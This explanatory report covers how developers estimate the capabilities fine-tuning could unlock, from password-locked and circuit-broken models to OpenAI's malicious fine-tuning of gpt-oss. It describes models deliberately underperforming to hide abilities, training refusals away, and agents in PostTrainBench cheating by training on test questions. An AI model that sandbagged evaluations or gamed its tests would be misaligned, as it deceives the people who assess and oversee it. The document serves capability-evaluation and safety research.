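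Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, estimate how much generally useful information a model takes from its training data, instead of counting examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer. The worse its prediction, the more bits it needs. They subtract the average number of bits the finished model needs for an answer it hasn't seen, and add up the differences. With random answers the total is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

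If the model already had the ability, the training examples should contribute little in total, and each should contribute less than the one before. If training has to teach the ability, the contribution per example may rise at first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of many separate facts. If each training example contains one of 1,000 facts at random, their formula implies that covering all of them takes about 7,500 examples. The first 1,000 examples would cover only about 630.

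They also preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, those parameters reached capacity at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for abilities the model already had, and at more than 1 bit per parameter for new ones. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. A task that builders have to teach to one model may therefore need only a little fine-tuning in its successor, if the successor's general training covers the related skills. A developer can calculate the measure only after fine-tuning, which limits its use in safety testing. It also depends on the training method, and so far it applies only to supervised fine-tuning.

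### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Naturally hidden abilities are hard to study because nobody can be sure they exist. Researchers have therefore hidden abilities in models on purpose and tried to recover them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had argued that fine-tuning could, in some circumstances, reveal abilities that prompting misses. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues investigated when it does in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

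They fine-tuned models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. On programming tasks, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 made little further difference. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. All of these numbers are well below 1,000, so the locked models correctly count as capable under the small-dataset definition.

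The recovery also spread beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others. Training on either mathematics or programming helped unlock the other, in some cases even when the two had different passwords. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked were much less effective.

Poor demonstrations limited how much ability fine-tuning recovered, even when there were many of them. When trained on examples written by the older, weaker Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, even good reference answers left a gap, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.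 Demonstrations written by the strong version of the model closed that gap.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on 64 of the best attempts and repeated the cycle up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism when the weak behaviour included enough correct answers to reward. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-parameter model, which hardly ever found a correct solution. It recovered nothing when the locked model produced only random text. Some supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations often let reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps.

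These results support the weaker version of the hypothesis better than the stronger one. The ability usually came back quickly when the testers could show the model how to do the task. It also came back when they could only check answers, provided the model sometimes got one right by chance.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested a way of hiding abilities that is harder to undo. It used circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal activity so that it can't produce certain answers. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability in both circuit-broken and ordinary password-locked models, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered what circuit-breaking had hidden. A developer that tested such a model on that task with careful prompts but no fine-tuning would have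 recorded a falsely low score. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

A follow-up qualifies the finding about steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a locked model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, then set a few components to their honest values. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90 to 103 per cent for fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers were enough to find the right adjustment, and pairs from school science questions helped to recover hidden knowledge on tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. But the method needs some honest answers from the model. When Le and colleagues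 built their reference without the password, they recovered only about 28 per cent of the gap on hazardous knowledge.

### The ceiling that real tests lack

In all of these experiments, the researchers could enter the password to see how well the model could perform, then calculate what share of that performance fine-tuning had recovered. Nobody has a password for a real dangerous task, so a developer whose variant scores 40 per cent can't tell whether fine-tuning has recovered nearly all of the model's ability or very little of it.

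Even a known performance ceiling can be misleading. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify those two. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration per test fully recovered the hidden performance of both, though the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the exercise. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of it, so a helpful-only model can still conceal its abilities.

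An ability that appears after training on one example was not necessarily there before. On the InterCode-CTF hacking exercises, the password that unlocked one model's deliberately hidden ability raised its score by 13 percentage points, while training on a single demonstration raised it by about 35. The hidden ability therefore accounts for little more than a third of the gain from training. The rest may be a new skill, better use of an old one, or partly luck, since the researchers kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test. Honest models improved too, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 per cent after a single example, because the opponent always made the same replies and the model could repeat the winning moves.

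The exercise also tested whether training a model to stop underperforming on a few tasks would stop it from underperforming on the rest. If so, testers would not need to train separately for every dangerous ability. The approach worked fairly well for the model that underperformed broadly, but not for the one that underperformed only on the hacking exercises.

Abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, probably because the builders trained the models to perform the task well with the password. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock in place from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. They also caution that these experiments concern abilities that some prompt could have elicited, and provide little evidence about what a large fine-tuning run could teach.

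Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability that a model has. Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model that, when given the password, answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as the original. Without the password, fine-tuning closed at most 19 per cent of the performance gap. This does not contradict the success reported in *The Elicitation Game*, which involved a programming task and a different model. A longer or better-designed training run might also have recovered more. But a tester without the password would have seen the model still mostly fail after fine-tuning, and could easily have concluded that it lacked the ability.

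## The gap between the tested model and the best one that could be built

A developer can define a new model's best performance exactly, even without a password that reveals it, as there is for a password-locked model. That definition is enough to work out what a test result implies about variants nobody has built.

### Achievable capability and the capability gap

Every variant has a true score, the score it would average over an unlimited supply of test problems of the same kind. Let S(r) be the true score of the variant that recipe r produces. Let R be the set of recipes that a stated builder can carry out from the starting model, with a stated budget and by a stated date. A student with one graphics card can't run a month of reinforcement learning on thousands of chips, so that recipe is outside the student's R. Then:

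*achievable capability = the maximum of S(r) over every recipe r in R*

*capability gap = achievable capability − the highest S(r) among the variants tested*

Researchers who automate fine-tuning have almost the same goal as safety testers. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that fine-tune other models, looking for the training solution that scores highest on a fixed test within a resource budget. In practice, the agents, like safety testers, can try only a limited number of solutions and end up with the best one they tried.

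Suppose a developer's variant has a true score of 42 and the capability threshold is 50. If another builder could repeat the developer's recipe, that builder's achievable capability is at least 42, because it is the maximum over all the recipes in the builder's R. But a developer deciding about release needs a reason to believe that the upper bound on this capability is below 50. Low-scoring variants alone aren't enough, because the best recipe may be one that nobody tried.

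Even the lower bound doesn't hold if the builder can't repeat the developer's fine-tuning, which may have used private data or more computing power than the builder can afford. That builder might never reach 42, and the capability gap would then be negative. The developer would have overestimated the danger from this builder, though perhaps not from a better-equipped one.

The random seed is part of the recipe, so the maximum is taken over all seeds, including lucky ones that no builder could identify beforehand. A builder who does ten runs gets the best of those ten, which will usually be lower than the maximum. The expected best of a given number of runs is therefore a more practical figure than the maximum.

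### Three builders with different options

The developer usually has the widest choice of training recipes on the day of release. It has every checkpoint, including the raw model from before general post-training, and it can combine private data with large-scale reinforcement learning. It is mainly short of time, since it normally has to finish testing before a planned release.

A customer of a fine-tuning service has a much narrower choice. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on its own computers without handing over the parameters. When METR used OpenAI's service for a study in 2024, it supported only supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small set of parameters. METR thought that full access might produce substantially stronger results. A provider can also screen the examples and close the service if customers misuse it, but *Hazards from Increasingly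 Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) warns that the filters on such services may be easy to get around.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a private one has its weights (parameters), so they can use any training method their hardware allows, and no provider can reject their data. Most of these people have far less money than the developer, but they can pool their resources. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model across a network 100 times slower than a data centre's, and training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. People can also merge models fine-tuned separately for different skills, although Chan and colleagues call it highly speculative that merging could produce one model with expert ability across several fields.

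If the developer searches harder than any outsider could, its best score is a reasonable estimate of the highest score outsiders could reach at that time. But R grows as methods improve. Someone who downloads a model's weights in 2026 can fine-tune them in 2028 with methods that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. A provider can retest its fine-tuning service when better methods appear, but a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

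### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers. Builders independently train variants of one starting model. The variants' true scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 4. The threshold is 50, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so any one variant has about a 0.6 per cent chance of crossing it.

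With 100 variants, the chance that none crosses is 0.9938 raised to the power of 100, or about 54 per cent, so the chance that at least one crosses is about 46 per cent. The table gives the results for other numbers of variants.

| Independent variants | Chance that at least one crosses 50 | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 40.0 |
| 10 | 6% | 46.2 |
| 100 | 46% | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 53.0 |

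The expected best of 100 scores equals the threshold, but the chance that the best score crosses it is slightly below half, because an occasional very high score pulls the average of the best scores a little above their median.

A developer that builds one variant has more than a 99% chance of getting a true score below 50. That chance is the same whether outsiders later build one variant or a thousand, but the danger is much greater if they build a thousand.

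Repeating the same recipe brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 variants to 100 raises the expected best score by nearly 4 points, but going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 3. If a builder finds a better recipe, with an average of 48 and the same spread, a single attempt has a 31 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and ten attempts have a chance of over 97 per cent. With the old recipe, the builder would need about 59 attempts for the same 31 per cent chance.

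The expected best score also depends on the spread. A standard deviation of 4 is close to the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos assumed when they planned comparisons of their Greek-language models, but other studies found a spread of 1 point or less between seeds. With a spread of 1 point, the expected best of 100 variants would be only 42.5. No realistic number of attempts would reach 50 by luck, so a builder would have to find a better recipe.

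### Choosing the winner from noisy scores

So far the example has used true scores, but testers can only measure scores with some error. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce on a test of 270 problems with one attempt at each. On a test with 40 problems, such as Cybench, the standard deviation would be nearly 8 points.

The variances of independent sources of variation add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 (4² + 3² = 5²). The best measured score among 100 variants is now about 52.5 on average, 12.5 points above the mean. Real differences between the variants account for only 16/25 of the variance in measured scores, so the variant with the best measured score has an expected true score of 40 + (16/25 × 12.5), or about 48.

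A developer could record a score of 52.5 and conclude that it had built a variant above the threshold, even though that variant's expected true score is below the threshold. The variant with the highest measured score is often not the best one. The highest true score among the 100 variants still averages 50.0, about two points more than the average true score of the variant the developer selected.

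Selecting a variant on noisy scores leads testers to overestimate its capability, while searching too little leads them to underestimate the capability that could be achieved. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel out.

A developer can correct much of the selection error by testing the chosen variant again on new problems. In the example, the second score would average about 48. It is harder to estimate the best variant's true score when nobody knows which variant is best. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that no method is free of bias for every possible set of scores. A common alternative is cross-validation, in which testers choose the winner on one part of the data and score it on another. This avoids the usual overestimate, but its results can vary widely, and the methods for reducing that variation can introduce a large bias.

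### Estimating the best of several runs

The worked example assumes that the builder knows the distribution of scores. The probability that all *n* independent runs score *v* or less is then the probability that one run does, raised to the power *n*. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) uses this rule to calculate the expected best of *n* runs. In practice, a developer has only the scores from the runs it has made.

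Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, adapted the calculation to such a sample. Suppose that a developer has made B runs with different scores and sorted them from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_B. The estimate is:

*expected best of n runs = the sum, over i from 1 to B, of vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]*

The part in square brackets is the estimated probability that vᵢ would be the best of *n* runs. If five runs scored 34, 38, 40, 42 and 46 (again invented), the estimated best score from one run is their average, 40. For two runs, the scores get weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the estimate is 42.2. For five runs, the estimate is 44.5, and the highest score gets about two-thirds of the weight.

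The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of scores the developer has already seen and can't exceed the highest of them. Entering *n* = 1,000 here would give a figure very close to 46, even if a thousand real runs would almost certainly include something better. Dodge and colleagues explicitly make no claim about budgets larger than the number of runs actually made. They designed the estimate to show how much tuning lay behind a published result.

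The best method can depend on the budget for trying different settings. In one experiment, researchers tried 50 random settings for each of two methods of classifying the sentiment of sentences. With fewer than ten trials, a simple statistical method had the higher expected score, but a neural network overtook it as the number of trials grew. A safety tester with a small budget might similarly settle on a method that a better-funded builder would abandon.

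Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for any *n* above one, unless the scores don't vary. The formula allows the same run to be drawn more than once, which gives too little weight to the highest scores. They derived an alternative without this bias, which gives 42.8 instead of 42.2 for the best of two runs in the invented example. They also ran simulations to test a common way of calculating confidence intervals by randomly resampling the observed scores. When the best of 20 runs was estimated from a sample of 50, intervals that should have contained the correct answer 95 per cent of the time did so only about 70 per cent of the time.

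*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, a reply by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), accepts that the original estimate is biased but still recommends it, because the unbiased version varied more from sample to sample and more often picked the worse of two models. That is a good argument for researchers comparing models, for whom an overestimate is about as harmful as an underestimate. In a safety test an underestimate is usually more dangerous, so the unbiased version may be the better choice. Neither version estimates the result of more runs than the developer has made.

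Extrapolating further requires an assumption about how the highest scores behave. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found that close to the best numerical settings, small departures reduce the score in a predictable way, and the seed adds random variation with a constant spread. By fitting this pattern to a set of runs, a tester can estimate the average score of the best possible settings, with a confidence interval.

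The method was tested on three kinds of training. One test used 1,024 fine-tuning runs of a small language model, with values chosen at random for five settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. The method was then used to predict the rest of the search from only 48 runs. An earlier method, from *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Its confidence bands became uninformative after about eight runs, while the new method's bands remained useful beyond all 48.

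In the worked example, the bell curve has no upper limit, so enough attempts would cross any threshold. Lourie and colleagues found that real searches approach a best average score, after which only a lucky seed can improve the result. That is encouraging for testers, but the limit applies only to the settings included in the search. A tester who varies the learning rate and batch size on one data set learns nothing about the limit for a different data set or training method. Few developers could also afford 48 full fine-tuning runs of a very large model.

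### When variants are related or the builder is skilled

All of these methods for calculating the best of several runs, including the confidence bands, assume the attempts are independent. But real variants share a starting model and often use the same public data and training software. If half of the variance in the invented scores comes from something all 100 variants share, the expected best falls from 50.0 to 47.1, and the chance that at least one crosses the threshold falls from 46 per cent to about 17.

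That makes outsiders who all copy the same recipe less dangerous than the table suggests, but it also makes the developer's own tests less informative. If a developer trains 100 variants on one poor data set, they may all score low. Their similar scores could make the result look precise, even though a builder with better data might easily beat them all.

Skilled builders also violate the assumption, because they learn from each attempt. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of Claude Opus 4.5 fine-tuning Google's small Gemma 3 model to write short Python functions. The first training run used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7 per cent of the problems. The agent then trained on 30,000 examples with two passes through the data and reached 37.3 per cent. Someone choosing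 settings at random could easily have repeated the failed run.

Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their formula requires random search. If an expert adjusts the recipe after each run, later runs score higher on average than earlier ones, as in the worked example, where the average rises from 40 to 48. A calculation based on the early runs will underestimate the expert's eventual best score.

### How much added effort has raised scores

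Past experiments give a rough idea of how much a score can rise with more effort. In its 2024 study, METR tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a research question. With a basic scaffold, the raw model solved 5 per cent of them. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's general post-training, solved 30 per cent. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most advanced scaffold raised the score by about as much.

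METR then tried to raise the score by rewriting the prompts, adding tools and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The score rose from 30 to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once someone has competently trained it to act as an agent, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

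The result is limited evidence about task-specific variants. METR did not train the acting model on demonstrations of the tasks, and it had access to the model only through OpenAI's services. Most of the tasks were also unrelated to dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to draw out already. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 per cent may understate what that model could do.

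In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare improvements across many tests by converting them into a common unit. They took a model trained with an amount of computation C and measured its score with an enhancement, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser. They then estimated C′, the training computation needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the computation would have.

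"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" surveyed enhancements made to models after their initial training. Most improved performance on the relevant test by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and several matched an increase of more than twentyfold. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools including a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the computing used in the smaller model's original training.

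These figures come from other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in each estimate. Many of the estimates are lower limits, because Davidson and colleagues could only establish that an enhanced small model had beaten some larger one. The gains are also narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction-following and none on many other language tests. A gain of 20 on one task doesn't make a model as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the computing power.

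In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small budget could improve an AI agent's hacking skill. They had eight hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. Without help from a stronger model or outside expertise, they improved an open-weight agent's performance on a set of school-level security exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to its baseline.

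Most of that gain came from giving the agent more computation while it worked, not from training it. Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes also helped, but it used more of the budget. A builder with very little money may therefore do best with hardly any fine-tuning. The gain also depends on the target, because someone examining a copy of a program can try again after a failure, whereas a live system may lock an intruder out. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when the agent had only one chance. The test set had only 36 exercises, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

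More recent results suggest that stronger models still need good elicitation. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold. One scaffold had different tools from the others, which may explain part of the difference.

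Spending has a similarly uneven effect. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examines completed attempts on Cybench and counts an attempt as a failure if it passed a limit of $0.80 before succeeding. Models solved more exercises without the limit, though some gained much more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing, but its original run had a low spending limit, so a larger budget might still help. On a separate test of defensive security work, extra spending didn't meaningfully improve results.

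### The same starting models at a later date

Few experiments keep the starting model and budget fixed while the builders improve, but *PostTrainBench* comes close. Rank and colleagues gave AI agents four small open-weight models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests covering subjects including mathematics, science and programming. For each pairing of model and test, an agent had ten hours on one H100 to produce the best variant it could, and it had to find its own data and choose its own methods.

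*TrainExplorer* used the same models, tests and time limit with newer agents. The table gives the variants' average score, with more weight on tests where ordinary post-training brings smaller gains.

| Builder of the variants | Average score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw starting models) | 7.5 | Both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | Rank and colleagues |
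| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer system | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 | Both |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best builder in the earlier comparison, and its models scored 23.2 per cent on average. Later agents reached 39.0 per cent with the same starting models and computing time. A tester who relied on Opus 4.6 would therefore have underestimated the score that became achievable within months by at least 15.8 points. A builder with more money could already have exceeded both scores, since the developers' own versions of the models scored 51.1 per cent after far more expensive training.

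The agents sometimes beat the developers' own versions, which are general assistants, because each agent could concentrate on one test. On a test of calling software functions correctly, a Gemma 3 model trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. A general model from an expert team can therefore score well below what a specialised model could achieve on a narrow task, even one trained on a tiny budget.

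Results varied widely between runs. On the function-calling test, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 per cent with a standard deviation of about 41 points, so a single run could have been badly misleading about that agent's ability to build a variant. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect this and gave those runs the starting model's score. Agents could also test intermediate models while they worked, and choosing among them by noisy scores may have inflated some results.

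None of the seven tests measures a dangerous ability, and the starting models are far smaller than those that developers worry about most, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to hacking or biology. But a few months made a large difference with no change to the starting models, which shows that the definition of achievable capability should include the date.

Lower costs have a similar effect, because more builders can afford a given recipe. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, whose training computation they valued at about $50 million, those limits would be $500,000 and $5,000. Chan and colleagues described the spread of cheaper methods. One of them, LoRA, had reduced the number of parameters that builders needed to train in GPT-3 by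 a factor of about 10,000, apparently without lowering performance. Combining LoRA with less precise storage of the parameters cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

The *PostTrainBench* variants cost up to about $30 each in computing time. Running the agent that trained Gemma 3 to write Python functions cost another $4.62. Fine-tuning a very large model would cost much more, but automated agents also reduce the need for expertise, and Davidson and colleagues left expertise out of their cost estimates.

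*TrainExplorer* also tested how much a better search for training methods improved the results. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 31.7 per cent in an ordinary coding scaffold and 39.0 per cent in the paper's own system. That system consults a library of more than 300 research papers before choosing a method, and it changes one part of the training recipe at a time to identify what helped. The agent changed its basic training strategy in 37.5 per cent of cases in the new system, compared with only 9.5 per cent in the ordinary scaffold, where it mostly kept adjusting its first idea.

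## How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst case

The agents in the *PostTrainBench* experiments searched for the variants of small models that scored best on harmless tests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI attempted a similar search with a much larger model and dangerous tasks, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model after release, so it wanted to know beforehand how capable an attacker could make the model. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can train the refusals away.

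gpt-oss comes in two sizes. The study used a near-final checkpoint of the larger one, which has about 117 billion parameters, and produced separate variants for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third area that its policy tracks, because the model was not close to the threshold there and more fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. OpenAI calls the threshold in each area High. Its main yardstick was o3, a reasoning model of its own that it had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

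### The assumed adversary

OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the ability to collect specialised data on harmful tasks. The adversary could spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, but lacked the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The adversary's seven-figure budget could be anything from about a tenth of the cost of the original training run to nearly all of it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. Wei and colleagues paid less than $36 for eight hours on one H100, and at that price the run would have cost no more than about $9.5 million. At the upper end of the budget, lack of expertise would be a bigger obstacle to training a new model than lack of computing power. OpenAI gives the budget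 as an assumption about the adversary and does not report how much its own fine-tuning cost, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI tried everything such a budget would allow.

OpenAI mostly used reinforcement learning, with the training software it uses for its own reasoning models. To avoid helping attackers, it published only a general description of the method and kept the fine-tuned parameters private.

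### Removing refusals and raising skill in biology

The study combined two kinds of training. The first produced a helpful-only model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. With modest adjustments to the settings, refusals fell to nearly zero while the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The second aimed to raise the model's skill in one area.

For biology, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser during training and had it practise alternating between reasoning, searching and reading the results, because the company had earlier found that browsing substantially raised scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public sets of biology questions, internal sets on organic chemistry and practical laboratory knowledge, and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research system. In early experiments, the model was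 furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The table shows how the resulting variant did on the four main biology tests. An 80th-percentile baseline is a score that about four in five of the experts did not exceed.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Variant compared with experts | Variant compared with o3 |
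|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
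| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished protocols written by experts | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

OpenAI's two accounts differ on the Tacit Knowledge results. In the paper, the variant beats o3 by one point, but in the model card, o3 has the highest score. A one-point difference in either direction would matter little by itself.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests during training, and OpenAI attributes most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. For example, the released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Once it stopped refusing, it could use knowledge it already had. Testing a helpful-only model with a browser would therefore have revealed most of the danger these tests can measure. Even training aimed directly at protocol errors did not bring the variant up to the expert level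 on ProtocolQA.

This is evidence against Steven Adler's expectation that specialised versions might clearly outperform general ones, at least for this model and these data. But the released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response, which supports his complaint that companies do not test their strongest versions.

OpenAI also tried asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise its score on Tacit Knowledge.

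SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more sets of questions on subjects such as virology and molecular biology. On average, the variant scored about the same as o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with a browser. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and tested them by hand. According to OpenAI's summary in the model card, the whole assessment placed the variant below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Two models with similar average scores on written questions can therefore differ in how useful they are for longer work.

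### Little gain in cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity variant on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from a high-school set, a university set and a set without a difficulty level. It kept a professional set for the final test and used Cybench, with overlapping exercises removed, to decide when to stop training. Using separate challenges for these two purposes avoids one of the errors described earlier, choosing a checkpoint that scored well on the final test by luck.

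The model had a browser and an isolated computer terminal with common hacking tools. Because people publish solutions to these challenges, OpenAI had o3 search for sites containing solutions and blocked those sites. It also blocked pages containing a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. OpenAI saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and based the final scores on an estimate of how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. On the professional set, the variant did slightly better than the model before training, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. In the model card, OpenAI puts the variant 3 percentage points below o3.

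The second test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete several connected steps. In one, the model had to exploit an online shop and move between its computers. Without hints, every model scored zero on all five, so the ranges could not distinguish a slightly improved variant from an unimproved one. The zero scores are still some evidence that all the models lacked skills needed for an unaided attack. OpenAI's paper implies that some attempts with hints succeeded, but its model card reports that none did.

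Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that helped most in biology, helped little on the cybersecurity tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. After training, the variant did not try to use the browser in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4 per cent.

Most of the failures OpenAI describes had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools, guessed at answers and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI was not surprised that security training did little to fix these habits, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools. The CyberForge results fit this explanation. Practice in the terminal transformed how the 12-billion-parameter Gemma worked, but the 31-billion-parameter one had less to fix. But if general working habits limited gpt-oss, a builder might gain more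 from a better scaffold than from more hacking exercises.

### Several methods with similar scores

OpenAI tried three other ways to improve the cybersecurity results. For supervised fine-tuning, it collected successful attempts by an internal precursor to o3. It also made a second version of the data in which gpt-oss reworded each message to bring the examples closer to its own style. Neither version improved the results.

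OpenAI also tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several next actions at each step and chose the best of them, which brought only minor gains. The third method was to allow more attempts. To estimate how many an attacker would need, OpenAI fitted this formula to its results:

*percentage solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for repeated attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If attempts are independent, α is 1. For example, if *p* were 5 per cent, a 75 per cent chance of success would take about 27 independent attempts, or about 730 if α were 0.5. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges, though it describes the method as naive. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of open-source code could make that many attempts, but someone trying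 to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI reports that none of these methods added more than 4 percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. Reinforcement learning, imitation and a different scaffold all produced scores close to those of the model before training. The range of achievable scores can be wider for other models. In the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero experiments, imitation training raised Qwen3-32B's overall score on similar exercises by about 10 points. gpt-oss probably gained less because it had already learned much of what such training can teach. METR's 2024 attempts to improve GPT-4 had similarly limited success.

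The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, though. One team chose all the methods, and they drew on much the same challenges, so the similar scores may reflect a shared weakness, as with the related variants in the worked example.

Four points also isn't negligible when the variant was only three points behind o3. OpenAI gives no result for a variant that combines the methods, so the study doesn't show whether their small gains would add up.

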